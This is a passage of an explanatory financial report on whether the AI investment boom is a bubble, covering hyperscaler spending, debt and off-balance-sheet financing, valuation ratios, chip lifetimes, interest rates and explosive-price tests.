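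The crypto and AI booms are connected through the mining industry. Mining is an extreme version of the race to invest described earlier, because the software fixes the number of new coins. When miners add machines, the software makes the puzzles harder, so they spend more in total but receive no more coins. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. It recovered, and in June 2024 it signed 12-year contracts to house AI chips for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and also began as a cryptocurrency miner. In November 2025 another miner, IREN, agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing for five years for about $9.7 billion.

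Bitcoin-mining chips can do only one kind of calculation, so they are useless for AI. AI companies instead wanted the miners' land and their connections to the power grid, which can take years to obtain. Those connections kept their value after the crypto crash because another industry urgently needed electricity. The converted miners now depend on AI customers to keep paying, and many have borrowed heavily to rebuild their sites.

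## How large is the AI investment boom, and who is paying for it?

Analysts call the companies that run the largest data centres *hyperscalers*. Four of them, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta, do most of the building. Their yearly capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, has risen almost fivefold since 2023:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
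| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 154 | 251 | 412 | 720–740 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans the companies gave with their October 2026 results. They had spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, including $210 billion in the third quarter, and would need to spend over $200 billion in the last quarter to meet their plans. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were delivering capacity late, but its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

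Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but the companies have not given figures. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be a rise of about 37%, half the 2026 growth rate.

Some of this money is not for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and its cloud business made up only about two-thirds of its spending in the third quarter. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share at roughly 75% for these four companies and Oracle. At that rate, the four will spend around $550 billion on AI in 2026.

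### Compared with earlier booms

The simplest yardstick is one year's investment divided by the same year's GDP, which is about $32 trillion for America in 2026.

| Boom | Year | Share of GDP | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% | All railway investment |
| American railways | Early 1870s | Nearly 5% | Railway construction |
| American telecom | 2000 | About 1.2% | Capital expenditure of telephone, cable and internet carriers |
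| American AI | Mid-2025 | About 1% | Data centres with their equipment, and factories for chips and other IT products |
| Four hyperscalers, everything | 2026 | About 2.3% | The worldwide plans in the first table |
| Four hyperscalers, AI only | 2026 | About 1.7% | Three-quarters of those plans |

Relative to the economy, the AI boom is therefore already larger than the telecom boom but much smaller than the railway booms. The last two rows are rough, because they include data centres outside America and leave out Oracle and the smaller companies that rent out AI computing. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve judged, more cautiously, that the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the telecom boom.

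The 2025 figure comes from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS bulletin that compares booms by how much investment rose relative to GDP, rather than by its level. This is fairer for cases like Japan in the 1980s, where the figures cover all business investment and would be large in any year. By this measure, the AI boom was about the size of the American shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial-property boom and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large as the AI boom.

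That comparison is already out of date. The four hyperscalers' spending has risen from about 0.6% of American GDP in 2023 to 2.3% in 2026, an increase of 1.7 percentage points in three years. The dot-com increase was about 2 points over six years. It included computers and software bought by businesses of every kind, whereas a handful of technology companies now do most of the spending. If four companies changed their plans, the effect would therefore be far larger than it could have been in 1999.

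Investment as a share of GDP also doesn't show how long the assets last. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. A railway company that stopped building still had a railway twenty years later, but Alphabet has to keep replacing equipment just to stay the same size.

### Why imported chips reduce the effect on growth

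Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth in the three years after 2022. They warn that the true contribution may be smaller, because companies import some of the equipment.

GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians estimate it by adding up spending and subtracting imports. Suppose a company builds a data centre in America for 100. By a common rule of thumb, the building costs 25 and the equipment 75. If the company imports 60 of that equipment, investment rises by 100, imports rise by 60 and GDP rises by 40. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes equipment that wasn't made in America, not because imports do any damage.

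If imports made up the same three-fifths of all the spending, the 0.4 points would shrink to less than 0.2. The real share is uncertain, partly because some of the price of a server assembled in Taiwan pays for design work that the chip company Nvidia does in California. Imports would also soften a bust, since foreign suppliers would bear 60 of every 100 in cancelled orders in the example.

Growth also depends on how much spending increases, not on its level. If the hyperscalers spent $730 billion again in 2027, they would keep many builders and engineers employed but add nothing to that year's growth.

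### Cash from existing businesses

Most of the money still comes from customers who buy advertising, software and cloud services or shop on Amazon. In the year to September 2026, the four companies' operations together brought in $62 billion more cash than the companies spent on capital expenditure. This surplus, called *free cash flow*, was $209 billion a year earlier.

In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in cash, but the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). That quarterly gap of about $35 billion is more than Amazon spent on property and equipment in some recent full years.

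Alphabet's gap was smaller, at $9.1 billion. The company covered it by selling $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares, and by halting share buybacks (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The quarter makes Alphabet's position look somewhat worse than it is. Operating cash fell by 13%, largely because of tax payments, unpaid customer bills and a growing stock of unsold goods, all of which can reverse. Over nine months, it was still up 13%. But capital expenditure more than doubled in a year, and no ordinary business can increase its operating cash that fast for long.

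### Bonds

The five largest cloud companies (these four and Oracle) issued $228.8 billion of bonds between January and 8 October 2026, after never issuing more than $50 billion in a year from 2018 to 2024, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026). Amazon has become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain, according to a Bloomberg ranking reported in 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (2026).

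Estimates of all AI debt are higher, but they differ. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a market estimate of $599 billion for the year to late November and a Federal Reserve figure of more than $680 billion by October. The Federal Reserve's figure includes some privately sold securities and leaves out others, so neither total contains the other. Both are more than four times the Federal Reserve's equivalent figure for the whole of 2023, which was $130 billion.

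AI now accounts for a large share of American corporate bond sales. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. The Federal Reserve estimates that AI makes up about 31% of this year's bond sales by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023. It puts outstanding public debt for AI at more than $1.1 trillion.

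Investors have started to charge more to lend. Data-centre developers with good credit ratings have had to pay up to 7.2% interest. The bonds of CoreWeave, a former crypto miner, fell sharply in October, and insurance against a default by Meta or Oracle became much more expensive. But four companies still raised $50 billion plus €15 billion in the week from 29 October, after AI share prices had begun to fall. Britain's railway companies also kept raising money long after their share prices peaked.

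Since the end of 2024 the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly earnings by $323 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). The higher earnings are some reassurance that the companies can pay interest, but the figure leaves out *depreciation*, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out, which a building boom increases more than any other cost. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% in a year.

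### Private credit

*Private credit* is lending by investment funds directly to companies, and the funds usually keep the loans until they are repaid. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private-credit loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all such lending, and projected that they would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Loans to AI companies average $169 million, compared with $90 million for loans to other companies.

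AI companies borrow at 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and other companies at 6.1. Lenders therefore seem to see AI companies as about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders have paid prices that only exceptional profits would justify. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the cash these companies will generate.

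That inference is reasonable but not certain, because lenders and shareholders receive different parts of a company's value. Suppose an AI company owes 50 and will turn out to be worth either 40 or 400, with equal chances. Its shares will be worth either nothing or 350, an average of 175. A stable company also owes 50 but is certain to be worth 60, so its shares are worth only 10. The AI company's shares are worth far more, but its lenders have a 50% chance of losing a fifth of their money, while the stable company's lenders lose nothing. A company can therefore have valuable shares and still be risky to lend to, so an AI company's lenders should probably charge more interest than average, whatever its shares are worth.

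The comparison also mixes different companies. The loans went to AI, "big data" and cloud software businesses, many of them fairly small, while the best-known share prices belong to very large companies that borrow mostly through bonds. The comparison therefore suggests that some lenders may be charging too little, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft's or Nvidia's shares are overpriced.

### Keeping the debt off the balance sheet

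A hyperscaler that wants a data centre without taking on the debt itself can have a separate legal entity build it. In the usual arrangement, described in the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), investors put some money into the entity, which borrows the rest. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, promises to rent the data centre and often gives guarantees. The rent repays the lenders, who are mainly private-credit funds and other large investors. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

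In October 2025, for example, Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to develop Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns the rest. The money pays for buildings, power and cooling, but not for the chips, which Meta buys separately.

Beignet Investor, which holds Blue Owl's stake, sold about $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049 and pay 6.58%. The fund manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of them.

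Meta starts paying rent in 2029, and its first lease lasts only four years, but it also guarantees part of the buildings' value. If it leaves within the first sixteen years and the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount, it must pay the shortfall, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed value is 20 and the buildings are worth 12, the shortfall is 8. A cap of 10 would cover all of it, while a cap of 5 would leave the joint venture 3 short.

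Meta is exposed through its stake, its rent and the guarantee. If the buildings are worth less than expected and the guarantee doesn't cover the shortfall, Blue Owl's investors lose money first, then the bondholders. Many of the bondholders are funds that invest other people's savings, so someone saving for a pension may be lending to Meta's landlord without knowing it.

Meta does not report the $27 billion as its own debt because it owns a minority of the venture and judges that it does not control the venture. A lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins, and Meta records the guarantee as a liability only to the extent that it expects to pay. Meta describes the deal in its accounts. It could borrow in its own name at roughly a percentage point less, so keeping the $27 billion off its balance sheet costs something like $270 million a year. In return, Meta shows less debt and can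 give up the building.

Some technology companies now have commitments much larger than their recorded debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the recorded debt of seven technology companies at just over $800 billion in mid-2026. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) describes another $3 trillion of commitments that the companies do not record as debt. More than $1 trillion of this is rent on leases that have not begun, and more than $2 trillion is guarantees and purchase contracts.

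Not all of the $3 trillion should be called hidden debt. A borrower has already received the money, whereas a company that has promised to buy chips or electricity will get them in return for its payments. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of such purchase commitments. The totals also aren't discounted for payments due years from now. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of 100 due in ten years is worth only about 61 today. But the commitments do make it hard for the companies to stop spending. Investors in British railway shares had the same problem in the 1840s, when they had put down 10% and were called on to pay the other 90% after enthusiasm had faded.

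EconoTimes reports that the largest American banks have $1 trillion of exposure to the AI boom, including to technology companies, developers, private-credit funds and electricity suppliers. The AI boom has therefore reached the banks in a way that the crypto boom did not. Exposure is the amount at stake, and nobody expects the banks to lose all of it.

### When suppliers fund their customers

Some AI companies raise money from their own suppliers. By the end of 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and rents much of its computing from Amazon. Critics call this circular financing, because some of the money Amazon invests comes back to it as sales.

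Whether investing in a customer inflates a company's revenue depends on where the customer would otherwise get the money. If a start-up with no customers spends the whole investment on its investor's cloud services, the investor reports sales that it funded itself, as telecom suppliers did in the dot-com boom. If it had given the services away instead, it would have the same amount of cash but no sales to report.

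Now suppose the start-up receives 100, spends it on computing and makes a product that outsiders buy for 150. The sales are real, and the investment only covered the start-up's costs until the outsiders paid. Suppliers have long financed their customers in this way. Brewers lend to pubs that sell their beer, and carmakers lend to people who buy their cars. The arrangement goes wrong when the supplier's money is the customer's main income, as it was for some of Lucent's customers.

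Anthropic is much closer to the second case, because it earns billions of dollars from customers unconnected with Amazon. The amounts are also relatively small. Even if Anthropic had spent the whole $8 billion on Amazon's cloud services, that would have been about 2% of the cloud business's revenue from 2023 to 2025, which was about $327 billion.

The effect on Amazon's profit is far larger. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, up from $18.2 billion a year earlier. This included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. After tax at 21%, that is about two-thirds of the quarter's profit, and most of it was a paper gain that Amazon could not spend on data centres. When investors raised Anthropic's valuation, Amazon's reported earnings rose, which made its shares look cheaper by their price-earnings ratio.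 Such investments can also produce losses. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in other companies in the third quarter, after a gain of $10.9 billion a year before.

Suppliers can also help customers pay without investing in them. According to the Federal Reserve's November report, chip designers often guarantee the future value of their chips so that smaller companies can borrow against them to buy more. The guarantees help sales while chips are scarce, but if chip prices fell, the designers would have to pay out just as their customers were ordering less.

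## Do expected profits justify the prices of AI companies?

In early November 2026, with AI share prices already falling, Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion and all AI-related companies together well over $25 trillion, according to the economist Dean Baker (2026) in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*. The formula from the first section, P = D / (r − g), gives a rough estimate of the payouts needed to justify that price. If investors require a return of 8% a year and expect payouts to grow 4% a year for ever, shares worth $25 trillion have to pay out about $1 trillion next year, or less if payouts then grow faster. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for a large part of the $25 trillion, but their combined free cash flow was only $62 billion in the year to September, because they are spending so much on data centres. People who buy these shares are therefore paying largely for what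 they expect the data centres to earn later.

### Three ratios that disagree

Krugman (2026) notes in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that just before the fall, AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Ratios for the whole market are therefore also a rough guide to AI shares.

The *forward price-earnings ratio* divides share prices by the profit that analysts expect over the next twelve months. Shiller's *cyclically adjusted ratio* divides them by average profit over the past ten years, after inflation, so that one unusual year has little effect. The *market value to GDP ratio* divides the value of a country's shares by its yearly output. It is also called the Buffett indicator because the investor Warren Buffett recommended it in 2001.

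| Measure | Dot-com peak | Before the fall of October 2026 | After the fall began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward price-earnings ratio | about 25 | about 22 (January) | 17.7 (5 November) |
| Cyclically adjusted ratio | 44 | 40 (9 September) | about 39 (early November) |
| Market value to GDP | 140% to 200% | 238% (second quarter) | probably over 200% (4 December) |

The forward ratio of 17.7 comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Profit forecasts had risen 34% during the year and share prices only 7%, so the ratio must have started the year at about 22. The two earlier figures for the cyclically adjusted ratio come from Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026). The latest figure comes from The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026) and is less reliable because AI helped to write the article.

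Peck (2026) calculates the record 238% in *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning*. Current Market Valuation's *Buffett Indicator Shows Stock Market is Strongly Overvalued* (2026) gets 244% by dividing $78.1 trillion by $32.06 trillion. Buffett's chart showed 200% in March 2000, according to Fortune (2026), but calculations with current data put that peak nearer 140%. The December entry is an estimate, but the S&P 500 was then only about 6% below its mid-August level, so the ratio cannot have fallen far.

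Shares look cheaper than in 2000 relative to forecast profits, about as expensive relative to average profits over the past ten years, and more expensive relative to GDP. A sudden rise in profits can make these measures disagree. Suppose a company earned 50 a year for nine years and 100 in the tenth, and all its shares together cost 2,000. They cost 20 times its latest profit but about 36 times its ten-year average of 55. The ratio of 36 overstates how expensive the shares are if profits stay at 100, and the ratio of 20 understates it if profits fall back to 50.

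The investment strategist Ed Yardeni (2026) takes an optimistic view in *US MARKETS CALL*, describing valuations as falling because profits are soaring. But some of the recent growth in profits came from the AI boom itself. *Over 400% of GDP* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management that second-quarter profits included $150 billion of unrealised gains at two technology companies. Profits per share grew 50% with those gains and about 20% without them. Amazon's paper gain on Anthropic, described earlier, is the same kind of profit. Careful forecasts of next year's profits should leave such gains out, but quoted growth rates often include them.

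The timing of costs also inflates profits. Nvidia keeps about $56 of every $100 in revenue as profit and reports it immediately. A company that buys $100 of chips spreads the cost over about six years, at about $17 a year. In the first year, the purchase adds roughly $40 to the two companies' combined profits, before anyone outside the industry has paid for any AI. If the buying stopped, Nvidia would lose its $56 of profit, but the buyer would still have a cost of $17 a year.

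Higher profits also explain much of the rise in market value relative to GDP. Peck notes that after-tax profits were 4% to 6.5% of GDP when Buffett wrote, and that they recently reached a record 13%. If the two figures are comparable, a market worth 238% of GDP costs about 18 times profits, whereas a market worth 200% of GDP cost 40 times profits when profits were 5% of GDP. Part of the rise in profits reflects a falling labour share, so this defence of current prices depends on the labour share staying low. American companies also earn profits abroad, which American GDP does not count. But the S&P 500 is also at a record of about 60% of world output, so foreign sales cannot explain the entire rise.

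Buffett defended high share prices in 2017 by pointing to low interest rates, but rates are no longer low. A ten-year US government bond paid 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At 17.7 times expected profit, companies would earn about 5.6% of their share price, only slightly more than the safe bond pays, although profits can grow while the bond's interest is fixed. In March 2000 shares compared much worse, earning about 4% when bonds paid more than 6%.

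Whether share prices look too high can depend heavily on which price-earnings ratio is used. Baker estimates that a return to the historical average ratio would take about $40 trillion off a market worth $80 trillion. But the forward ratio, which uses expected earnings, is already below its ten-year average of 19.1. Leger's model, which uses the cyclically adjusted ratio, predicts that the S&P 500 will return just 1.3% a year before inflation over the next 16 years. Such forecasts rest on little evidence, because Shiller's figures begin in 1881 and cover only nine separate 16-year periods. Leger also finds that the cyclically adjusted ratio is a weak guide to returns over the next one to five years.

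### What a trillion dollars of equipment has to earn

Another approach is to calculate how much the new data centres have to earn, without using share prices. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years and is then worth nothing, and they want a 10% annual return. The equipment has to bring in about $264 billion a year after running costs, such as electricity and staff. Because later payments are worth less today, the five payments are worth $240 billion, $218 billion, $198 billion, $180 billion and $164 billion, which add up to $1 trillion.

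| Useful life of the equipment | Cash needed each year for a 10% return | Cash needed each year for a 16% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | $445 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $305 billion |
| 6 years | $230 billion | $271 billion |
| 8 years | $187 billion | $230 billion |

The table includes a 16% column because some AI companies already face such rates. The interest rate on CoreWeave's long-term debt passed 16% in October 2026, as Baker (2026) reports in *Is CoreWeave's Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End*. When lenders lose confidence in AI, they charge higher interest, so AI data centres have to earn more to break even.

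Customers have to pay more than the amounts in the table, which leave out running costs. If those take 40% of revenue, $264 billion of cash requires $440 billion of revenue. But part of the spending is on buildings. If they take up a quarter of the trillion and last twenty years, the cash needed each year for a 10% return falls from $264 billion to about $227 billion.

Storm puts planned investment in data centres at $5 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If companies spent $1 trillion of this each year, all on equipment, they would have five years' worth of equipment running by the end of 2030. It would need to bring in $1.3 trillion a year after running costs, or about $940 billion a year if it lasted eight years.

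### How long does an AI chip stay useful?

The annual cash needed to earn a 10% return more than doubles if equipment lasts three years instead of eight. Storm warns that AI chips and servers could be economically obsolete within two or three years, while Alphabet assumes six. In 2025 Amazon shortened its assumed life for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, but Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

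Most chips still work after three years, but their owners retire them when something else would earn more in the same space. Suppose a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, and a new chip does three times as much work with it as an old one. If the old chip's work sells for 20 a year, the new chip's sells for 60. The new chip costs 30 a year to buy, which leaves 30, so the owner replaces the old one.

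If the price of work falls to 10, the new chip earns 30 and costs 30, so the owner keeps the old chip, which now earns only 10. A long working life can therefore be a bad sign for investors, if chips last because computing has become too cheap to justify replacing them. The rent that old chips earn is a better guide for investors than the chips' age.

Optimists can reply that computing is scarce and that older chips can run simpler models. This argument is good while the shortage lasts, and the companies that own the chips know better than outsiders what rent the chips earn. But if six years is too long a period over which to spread the chips' cost, these companies have been reporting too much profit. Equipment that cost 600 adds 100 a year to costs over six years and 200 a year over three, so if it lasted only three years, reported profits would be 100 a year too high until the owner wrote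 off the remaining 300.

### Who pays whom

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in $261 billion of profit, so a market value of $5 trillion would be about 19 times yearly profit. Ren and Reinicke put Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio at just under 50 in January 2026, less than a quarter of Cisco's in 2000.

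If Nvidia paid all $261 billion to its shareholders next year and they required a 10% return, the payments would then have to grow by a little under 5% a year to justify a price of $5 trillion. That forecast is reasonable if 2026 was a normal year for profits.

Baker assumes a much higher required return and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. If investors want 15% or 20% a year because Nvidia's success is far from certain, its profits must reach 25% to 30% of all corporate earnings by 2036 to justify the share price. Such a high return is unusual for a large and profitable company, so the calculation mainly shows how much the result depends on the chance of failure.

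Nvidia's revenue is a cost to other AI companies. In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, and specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Adding up the revenues of AI companies counts the same money several times. Suppose a law firm pays an AI developer 100. The developer pays a cloud company 70 for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker 50 for chips. The three companies' revenues add up to 220, but only 100 came from outside the industry, and in the end that 100 has to cover all their costs and profits.

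OpenAI's revenue comes mostly from people and businesses that use its models. Xinhua reports that at the end of November this revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. A year's revenue at that pace would be less than half of Nvidia's sales to data centres in a single quarter. Baker (2026) estimates in *On the Money* that OpenAI and Anthropic need at least $1 trillion a year to break even, and more likely $1.5 trillion.

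Even if Anthropic's revenue were twice OpenAI's, their combined revenue would be only $150 billion. If that doubled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in under three years, but if it grew 25% a year, it would take more than eight. Baker reports that growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter.

Money also comes in from outside the AI industry. Amazon's cloud business took in about $129 billion in 2025, mostly from companies that use it for storage and ordinary software, though some came from AI developers such as Anthropic. Alphabet and Meta use AI to choose which advertisements people see, and they report the extra income as advertising revenue. OpenAI's figures therefore understate what AI earns, while the cloud companies' figures overstate it. Outsiders cannot properly separate AI income from other income using published accounts.

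### Can AI companies keep the profits?

Optimists can point to demand. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), which would take it to about $740 billion. AI models are still improving quickly, and companies can charge more for a model that finishes a day's work than for one that answers a question. Wang and Chen find that the largest infrastructure companies' revenue, high margins and scarce products substantially support their share prices.

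Pessimists reply that Nvidia's sales show how much its customers are willing to invest, not how much they will earn. Telecom equipment makers also had excellent sales in 1999. American Affairs (2026) argues that end users will spend as much as the industry forecasts only if AI makes them hugely more productive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites an estimate that the industry will fall $800 billion short of the revenue it needs.

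Even if AI speeds up economic growth and moves income from workers to the owners of companies, the prices of leading AI companies make sense only if those companies capture the extra profits. Krugman doubts that they will, because Chinese companies offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that perform nearly as well for a fraction of the cost. Productivity is so far growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average, but Krugman allows that the payoff from AI may still be to come.

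AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text equal to about three-quarters of a word. According to Baker's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), the most advanced American models cost as much as $40 per million tokens of output, while a cheap Chinese model costs 47 cents for a million tokens, enough for 75 papers of 20 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models at about 50 cents per million. At that price they would have to sell a quintillion tokens (a 1 followed by 18 zeros) to earn $500 billion. That is equivalent to 75 trillion papers, which Baker finds implausible.

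This is more plausible than it sounds, because papers are a poor measure of how people use AI. An AI agent can read and write millions of tokens to finish one programming task. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about twenty times as many as a year earlier. Baker's quintillion a year is about 64 times that rate. Much of Google's total was input or free use, so it would not have earned 50 cents per million, but growth on that scale is possible.

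Baker's further claim that almost nobody has any use for the most expensive models seems too strong, since OpenAI could hardly earn $50 billion a year if all its customers were content with the cheapest option. The share of work that needs the best model matters more. If an error in a legal contract or software costs thousands of dollars, saving a few dollars on tokens makes little sense. But cheap models keep improving too, so a developer that wants to go on charging $40 has to keep paying for research to stay ahead. OpenAI's revenue was flat after it released a new model in the autumn, which suggests that staying ahead may not be enough.

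Competition of this kind hurts AI developers most. Open-weight models also need computing, so a price war among developers could help the cloud companies and Nvidia if people used much more AI as a result. Krugman suggests that even hyperscalers may be "future WorldComs". For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta this seems exaggerated, because they have large profits from other businesses. The comparison is much more apt for indebted companies that mainly rent out AI computing.

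Nvidia also faces competition. Its gross profit was 74.8% of revenue, and it expects 71% to 72% next quarter. If rivals forced it to cut prices by 40%, goods that cost 25 to make and sell for 100 would sell for 60, and its gross profit on them would fall from 75 to 35. Data-centre owners would then need less revenue to pay for their chips. Because high chip prices help Nvidia's shares but hurt its customers' shares, it is hard to justify the most optimistic forecasts for both at once.

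### What do interest rates suggest?

Bond prices are one way to check how much growth investors expect from AI, as Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If enough investors expected AI to make the economy grow explosively, interest rates would have to rise to persuade people to lend.

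Suppose people require a real return (the return after inflation) of 1% a year for waiting, plus one percentage point for each point of expected income growth. The real interest rate is then 3% if they expect growth of 2%, and 11% if they expect growth of 10%. The prospect of AI killing everyone would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

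Ten-year US government bonds paid 5.02% in December, which is nowhere near such a level. After inflation of 2% or 3% a year, that leaves a real return of 2% or 3%. The yield has risen from about 3.5% in early 2023, but government borrowing, oil prices and the Federal Reserve's expected rate rises could all account for that. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term interest rates tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely.

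Another possible explanation is that workers who fear AI will replace them save more, which pushes interest rates down even if they expect the economy to grow quickly. The study also covers fairly few releases, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. Still, bond prices do not support the idea that investors as a whole expect explosive growth soon.

But AI share prices can be justified without explosive growth. The $1 trillion a year from the start of this section is about 3% of American GDP, and companies could earn it by replacing existing spending on software and labour. Explosive growth might not even raise share prices, because investors would require a higher return. The share in the first section pays a dividend of 5 and is worth 100 at a required return of 8% and growth of 3%. If AI raised both the required return and growth by two percentage points, the price would still be 100.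 If competitors and customers got all the benefits, the company's growth would stay at 3% while the required return rose to 10%, and the share would be worth 71.

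## Do the standard tests find a bubble in AI shares?

The valuations in the previous section all depended on profit forecasts. Some statisticians avoid forecasts by studying only how prices move. The standard tests look for price growth that speeds up, as it did in the earlier example of a rational bubble. The fundamental value in that example started at 100 and grew 3% a year, while a bubble of 20 grew 20% a year. The share price rose about 6% in the first year, 8% in the sixth and 11% in the eleventh, because the bubble made up more of the price each year.

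### How the explosive-price test works

Most researchers now use a test that the econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in 2015. They fit a simple formula to past prices:

change in price this month = a + b × last month's price

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the price, so that a rise from 10 to 11 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 110. If b is zero, last month's price doesn't help predict the next change, and the price is a random walk. If b is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If b is positive, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets, a pattern statisticians call *explosive*. With b at 0.02, for example, a 65% rise in a share's price adds one percentage point to its expected monthly growth.

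A boom and the crash that follows it can cancel out in this formula, because over the whole period the price went up and came back. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore search many shorter periods:

1. Choose a start date and an end date, fit the formula to the months between them, and divide the estimate of b by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.
2. Keep the same end date, try every earlier start date, and record the largest result. This is the score for that end date.
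3. Repeat for every end date. The highest score of all is the test statistic.
4. Simulate thousands of random walks, which contain no bubble, and put each one through the same steps. The 5% threshold is the value that only one in twenty of them exceeds.
5. Date the start of an explosive spell to the month when the score rises above its threshold, and the end to the month when it drops back below.

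The simulations are necessary because the search covers so many periods that some will look explosive by luck. Monthly prices from 1975 to 2025 give about 158,000 combinations of start and end dates for periods of at least 50 months.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran the test on the Nasdaq index from 1975 to 2005, adjusted for consumer prices. The test statistic was 2.199, just above the 5% threshold of 2.175, and the explosive spells were May 1996 and November 1999 to March 2000. When they extended the data to the end of 2025, the statistic was unchanged, but the threshold rose to 2.239 because high values are more likely to occur by chance in a longer sample. The dot-com boom then passed only at the 10% level. If the test barely detects the best-known technology bubble, its failure to detect one in AI shares is not very reassuring.

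### Explosive spells in single shares

Two of the test's inventors have applied it to AI shares. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, reported bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in six of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, but not Apple). They reported in *From Innovation to Speculation* (June 2026) that most of the seven still showed clear signs of a bubble, "concentrated in a few names like Nvidia".

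Yet when Chen and colleagues ran the test on monthly prices, they found no explosive spell in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, and signals in only four of the seven shares (Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia). So researchers using the same test can disagree about whether there is a signal, as well as what it means. Choices such as how many years of data to include can change the result, as the rising threshold for the Nasdaq shows.

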